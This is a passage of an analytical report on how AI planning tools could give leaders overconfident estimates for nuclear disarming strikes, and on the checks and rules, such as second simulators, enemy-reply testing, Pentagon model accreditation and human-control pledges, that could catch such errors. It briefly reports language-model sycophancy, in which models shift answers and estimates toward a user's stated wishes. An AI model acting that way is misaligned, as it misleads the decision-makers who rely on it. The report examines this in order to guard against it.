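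For military staffs, this suggests that a tool with confident estimates, even accurate ones, may do nothing to reduce officers' own overconfidence. Training with a tool that gives cautious estimates might help. If officers learned to say 75% where they used to say 90%, some bad strikes would no longer meet a leader's threshold for approval, but neither would some good ones, because the officers would be no better at telling them apart. The training could also do harm by making people more cautious when they are already too cautious, as the Canadian intelligence analysts in Friedman's survey of the research seem to have been.

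The study does not justify giving a commander a false success rate in a crisis. Participants saw the program's answers during practice and then worked alone, and the researchers reject covertly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They tested one visual task in a single session, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts or extends to experts. The program was also right 94% of the time, and its low stated confidence hid that accuracy. If a war simulation has no data on the enemy's decoys, lowering its estimated chance of success from 85% to 70% would not fix that flaw.

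### Models that agree with the user

Training on human ratings can also teach a model to agree with its user, because people like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to adjust their answers to the user's views, and that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much.

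Suppose an aide types, "The president wants to act tonight. How likely is this plan to work?" If the first sentence raises the model's estimate from 60% to 75%, the extra 15 points reflect the president's wish to act but are presented to her as evidence that the plan will work. The aide may not have meant to influence the estimate. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the model the same file twice, once with a note that the president favours the strike and once with a note that she opposes it. Any consistent difference between the two estimates would come from the note.

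A model may also accept an assumption without working out what follows from it. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when an AI system is asked to adopt the view that AI will progress quickly, it merely raises its estimates on all questions about AI. A model told to assume that enemy troops are demoralised might similarly raise its estimate of every plan's chance of success, including that of an attack on unmanned missile silos, where morale hardly matters.

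### Several advisers, one system

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that the enemy is preparing to attack. Her general, her intelligence chief and her ambassador each tell her that it is. If each is right 80% of the time and they judge independently, each report multiplies the odds by four. Together, the three reports raise the odds to 64 to 1, and she should be about 98% sure. But if all three relied on the same AI summary, their reports count as only one. The odds are then 4 to 1, and she should be only 80% sure. None of the three has been dishonest, and each may be reassured that the others agree.

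Using models from different companies helps less than it might seem, because their errors are often similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The developer of the best open-source system in Metaculus's spring tournament included Grok because its errors differed more from those of the other models.

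Adding more advisers does not necessarily help either. Wilson reports that in the summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than a team of only the ten best. A leader would learn more from two advisers who used different evidence than from ten who read the same summary.

### An experiment with planning staffs

To measure reliance directly, researchers need a problem with a known right answer. They could treat one campaign simulation as the real world and give planning staffs a tool that runs a flawed copy, in which the enemy's mobile launchers stay in their garages. Running the same plan many times in both versions might give an actual success rate of 60%, while the tool reports 85%.

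The researchers would then randomly assign real staffs from headquarters or staff colleges to four groups. The first would get no estimate, the second the correct 60%, and the third the inflated 85%. The fourth would get the correct 60% and a misleading intelligence file that made the plan look better, to test whether staffs reject sound advice. Every officer would privately write down the chance of success before and after seeing the tool's figure, and each staff would then recommend striking or waiting. Within each group, the members of half the staffs could share one tool, while the members of the other half used separate tools built on different data. Giving a random half of the officers a course on AI errors beforehand would test the effect of training, which the West Point comparison could not do.

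If staffs' estimates typically vary by about 15 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups would take about 36 staffs in each, or 144 across all four groups. Staff colleges could collect data from that many over several years of ordinary exercises.

The weight w that an officer gives the tool's figure is the shift in the officer's estimate divided by the gap between the first estimate and that figure. If officers who began near 60% gave the inflated figure of 85% a weight of 20%, they would end at 65%. With the values used here, that shift would change the decision from waiting to striking only when q was between about 0.46 and 0.51. With a weight of 80%, they would end at 80%, and the range would extend down to 0.31.

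## Whether testing and rules can catch a false result before a decision

A leader who receives an 85% estimate can seldom judge it herself, so her staff must find any errors before she sees it. Several tests can help, and US regulations require some of them for military simulations. The better-known rules on human control mostly concern who gives the order to use a weapon, and hardly address the accuracy of the information behind that order.

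### A second simulator

The staff can run the top-scoring plan through a simulator that another team built. If the plan scored highest because the first simulator overrated it, the second should score it lower, unless it has the same error. In the earlier example, the best of 100 plans scores 85% on average, although every plan's real chance of success is 60%. The table shows the average score that plan would get from a second simulator with errors of the same size, at different levels of correlation between the two simulators' errors.

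| Correlation between the simulators' errors | Average second score |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 60% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 1 (identical) | 85% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the plan would still score above the leader's 81% threshold more than 40% of the time.

American simulators probably share many errors. *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. This stops a contractor from making the enemy unrealistically weak. But if the agency has missed a tunnel complex, two simulators that follow its estimates will both leave the tunnels out. A simulator built on an ally's intelligence would be a better check than a second American one.

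A staff can also spoil this check by repeating it. If it sends 20 of the equally good plans to the second simulator and briefs the leader on the one that scores highest there, that plan's score averages 79% even when the two simulators' errors are unrelated. The staff should either choose one plan beforehand and submit only that one, or tell the leader how many it submitted.

### The enemy's best reply

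Planners usually want their plan to work, so a separate team should look for the enemy reply that defeats it. Researchers exposed a weakness in the Go program KataGo this way, by training another program to beat it.

If the team tests 300 randomly chosen enemy replies and none defeats the plan, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the possible replies would. But the enemy will not choose at random and needs only one reply that works, so the team should concentrate on the plan's likely weak points. It should also record which replies it tried.

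A search inside the simulator misses any reply that the simulator does not allow. Compton and colleagues also warn that officers may change a war plan to beat a contrived model of the enemy, which would raise the plan's score without improving the plan. Human players should therefore be free to propose moves that the software lacks, as Van Riper did with his motorcycle messengers. If the organisers overrule such a move, the leader should hear about it.

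### Changing the assumptions until the plan fails

Suppose, as before, that a plan scores 85% if the enemy's mobile launchers all stay in their garages for the first hour, and 40% if half of them leave. If the score falls steadily between those points, it drops below 81% once more than about 4% of the launchers have left. The leader can then ask her intelligence chief whether he is sure that at least 96 of 100 launchers would still be there. He can answer that much more reliably than he can judge whether the whole plan will work.

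Assumptions can also fail in combination. With 20 doubtful assumptions and two settings for each, there are over a million combinations. At 10,000 times real time, simulating a one-day war once for each combination would take one computer about 105 days. A staff can at least change each pair of assumptions together, which takes only 190 runs and less than half an hour, though no number of runs will test an assumption that nobody listed.

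### Counting plans and keeping records

A briefing should state how many plans the software tried, because the top score among 100 plans needs a larger correction than the top score among three. Software can log the number automatically, but staff may still understate it. If they ran the search five times with different definitions of success and reported only the last search, the true number would be five times the reported one. To prevent this, they could record the definition of success and the main assumptions before the search begins, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. Even an accurate count would not reveal a fault that raises every plan's score.

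A record of past forecasts can expose overconfidence if someone knows how the forecasts turned out. Suppose a tool gives its plans an 85% chance of success when they succeed 60% of the time. A standard statistical test on 20 comparable forecasts would detect the overconfidence about three times in four. An army could collect 20 results from exercises, but no government has tried to disarm a nuclear-armed state, so no real results exist for that kind of plan.

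Staff can keep records on parts of the plan, such as how many missiles fail at launch or how long a bombed runway stays closed, but those records are little help in predicting how enemy leaders would respond. The records also lose much of their value whenever a supplier replaces the AI model inside the tool.

### How the 85% would be reported

Under these rules, the leader would receive a page of results instead of a single figure. The entries below are invented.

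| Line in the briefing | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score on the original simulator | 85%, with a margin of less than one point for chance |
| Plans tried | 100, with an average score of 60% |
| Score on a second simulator | 73%; both use the same estimate of enemy forces |
| Score against the best enemy reply found | 45%, if the enemy disperses its launchers at the first warning |
| Point at which the plan no longer justifies a strike | More than 4% of launchers leave in the first hour |
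| Past forecasts | No comparable strike; 13 successes in 20 exercises for plans that scored about 85% |
| Not tested | Decoys; whether the enemy would launch before the attack arrived |

If the 85% scores were accurate, there would be only about a 2% chance of 13 or fewer successes in 20 exercises. A leader who thinks there is a 30% chance of being attacked first needs a success rate above 81% to justify a strike, and neither the second simulator nor the test against the enemy's best reply reaches that. If she puts the chance of attack at 50%, she needs 61%. The second simulator's 73% would then justify a strike, but the 45% against the enemy's best reply would not, so she has to judge whether the enemy would disperse its launchers in time.

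The checks sometimes reject good plans. If a plan's real chance of success is 85% and the second simulator's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the plan will score below 81% about a third of the time. Rejecting it could be a serious loss if the enemy really is about to attack.

Checking a result can also take much longer than producing it. At 10,000 times real time, one computer can simulate a one-day war 1,000 times in under two and a half hours, while a team of people looking for the enemy's best reply may need days or weeks. Governments could check their standing plans in peacetime and recheck only what has changed, but a crisis changes some of the most important facts, as submarines go to sea and launchers leave their garages. If staff have no time for a check, they should write "not checked" on the relevant line of the briefing. This might make a leader more careful, though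 one who expects missiles within the hour may strike anyway.

### The Pentagon's rules on models

The Pentagon's Instruction 5000.61 covers models and simulations that support its decisions. It requires verification, which checks that a model works as its designers intended, and validation, which checks how accurately the model represents the real world for a particular use. An official must then certify the model as acceptable for that use, a step called accreditation. *Air Force Instruction 16-1001* (2020) also sets mandatory procedures for models that the Air Force owns or manages.

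Tying a simulation's approval to one use is a useful safeguard. An Air Force accreditation for choosing future aircraft does not cover judging a first strike, so moving WarMatrix from force design to operational planning should require a new accreditation.

The basic rule is weaker in other respects. Each service has the final say on how its own forces are represented in widely shared simulations, so the Air Force judges whether the simulated bombers are realistic, even though it may want to show that its bombers can do the job. The people who validate a model must document its assumptions, limitations and data sources. But the rule treats estimates of uncertainty as a supplement, and does not require anyone to report how many plans a search tried.

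A second rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), is much stricter. It bars testers from validating a simulation with data that developers used to build or train it. It also notes that more runs do not reduce systematic error, and requires every report to include an estimate of uncertainty. If testers cannot get live data, they can use sensitivity analysis, comparisons with more detailed models or expert review, but the lack of data may prevent accreditation.

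A simulation of a disarming strike would be hard to accredit by that standard, because nobody has live data on how a nuclear-armed enemy would respond. But the manual covers simulations that replace live tests of systems the department is acquiring, such as a new missile, and does not cover war plans. Even for major acquisition programmes, the Pentagon's director of testing can let a simulation be used without accreditation. Commanders in a crisis would have stronger reasons to ask for a similar exception.

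It is unclear how far these rules apply to language models. The basic rule doesn't mention AI, but it defines a model broadly, as any physical, mathematical or logical representation of something. A language model that plays a foreign president seems to meet that definition. The Defense Intelligence Agency would then have to decide how accurately it represents the president, and there is no obvious test for that. A language model that only writes or criticises plans doesn't represent anything in this sense, so the rule may not apply to it.

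The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers the testing of AI systems, but it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. It therefore leaves out the techniques that matter most here, self-play and the language models in tools such as Thunderforge. The manual does require testers to keep an independent set of test cases that developers never see, including conditions unlike those in the training data, and this requirement would still suit planning tools.

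### The rules on human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Their statements differ in wording, and the states have not agreed on definitions or enforcement. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also finds broad agreement on the principle but differing views among states and experts.

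| Statement or rule | What it places under human control | Does it cover planning and simulation? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons | Arguably, because of "informing" |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| China, 2025 | Relevant weapons systems | No |
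| Russia, 2026 | The "field of nuclear weapons" generally | Unclear |
| India, 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Not explicitly |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | Carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear use | No |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, 2023 | The use of force with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No |

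The first statement is the broadest because it includes the word "informing." The United States used the word again in May 2026, when it promised to keep a human in the loop for both informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. That promise seems to cover a planning tool that estimates the success of a nuclear strike. But it doesn't require the human to check the estimate, so a colonel who only copies the software's 85% onto a slide would satisfy it.

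The same wording appears in the "blueprint for action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint. Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* reports that nearly 60 countries supported this non-binding document. China agreed to its narrower statement with the United States two months later.

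UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 concerns AI in the military domain as a whole, which is broad enough to include planning and simulation. Russia and Pakistan submitted views in response. Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "reliability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so this one does not oblige any state to give its leaders tested estimates.

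Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to weapons, so it does not cover software that recommends a campaign. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the 2023 version was still in force in May 2026 and that it leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

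The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the weapons directive by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the memorandum also called for a general policy on AI in national security systems, which could cover planning tools even if the weapons directive does not. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable", but a planning tool could obey every instruction and still overestimate a strike's chances of success.

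American targeting doctrine is closer to planning, and the human role in it may shrink. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. People now initiate actions, but a new chapter describes possible future systems in which AI initiates them and people monitor them. The chapter also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

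### "Humans make decisions"

Around the end of April 2026, during the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a similar assurance. Congress was asking about AI's role in choosing targets. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he said, adding that AI was not making lethal decisions.

His assurance could be true even of an overconfident strike. Suppose the leader who sees a 30% risk of attack receives the 85% estimate, thinks about it overnight and orders the strike. No machine has chosen for her, and she could have refused. But if the true figure is 60% rather than 85%, she has made a mistake, and would have waited had she known. Her decision would still be consistent with the American, Chinese and Indian promises and with section 1638.

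Human control protects against a machine that fires by itself, and people sometimes catch a machine's mistake. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a satellite warning of a few American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. A leader who is given only a predicted success rate for a strike has no comparable independent reason to doubt it, and the number may be plausible.

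A Pentagon official told CNN that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. This makes clear who is accountable but does not help an operator notice an error. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said investigators of the Minab school strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. A leader could ask this more useful question before a strike too, and the briefing page would contain part of the answer.

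At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI shortens the time in which a person can intervene. This is a strong objection to having an officer approve targets every few minutes. It applies less directly to a simulated campaign, because a leader could study a false 85% result for a week and still miss the error if her staff never tested the plan.

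In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) of the Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He warns that algorithms may give commanders menus of options that leave out more creative solutions, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. He wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits.

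Audits would help most if they examined the estimates behind war plans as well as the chain of command. An auditor could take ten old plans, run each on a simulator the planners had never used, and check how many other plans the planners had discarded. Much of this work would have to stay secret, and the auditors might rely on the same intelligence about the enemy as the planners did. They could still find out whether the tests listed in the briefing had been run, which they could not learn from a promise of human control.
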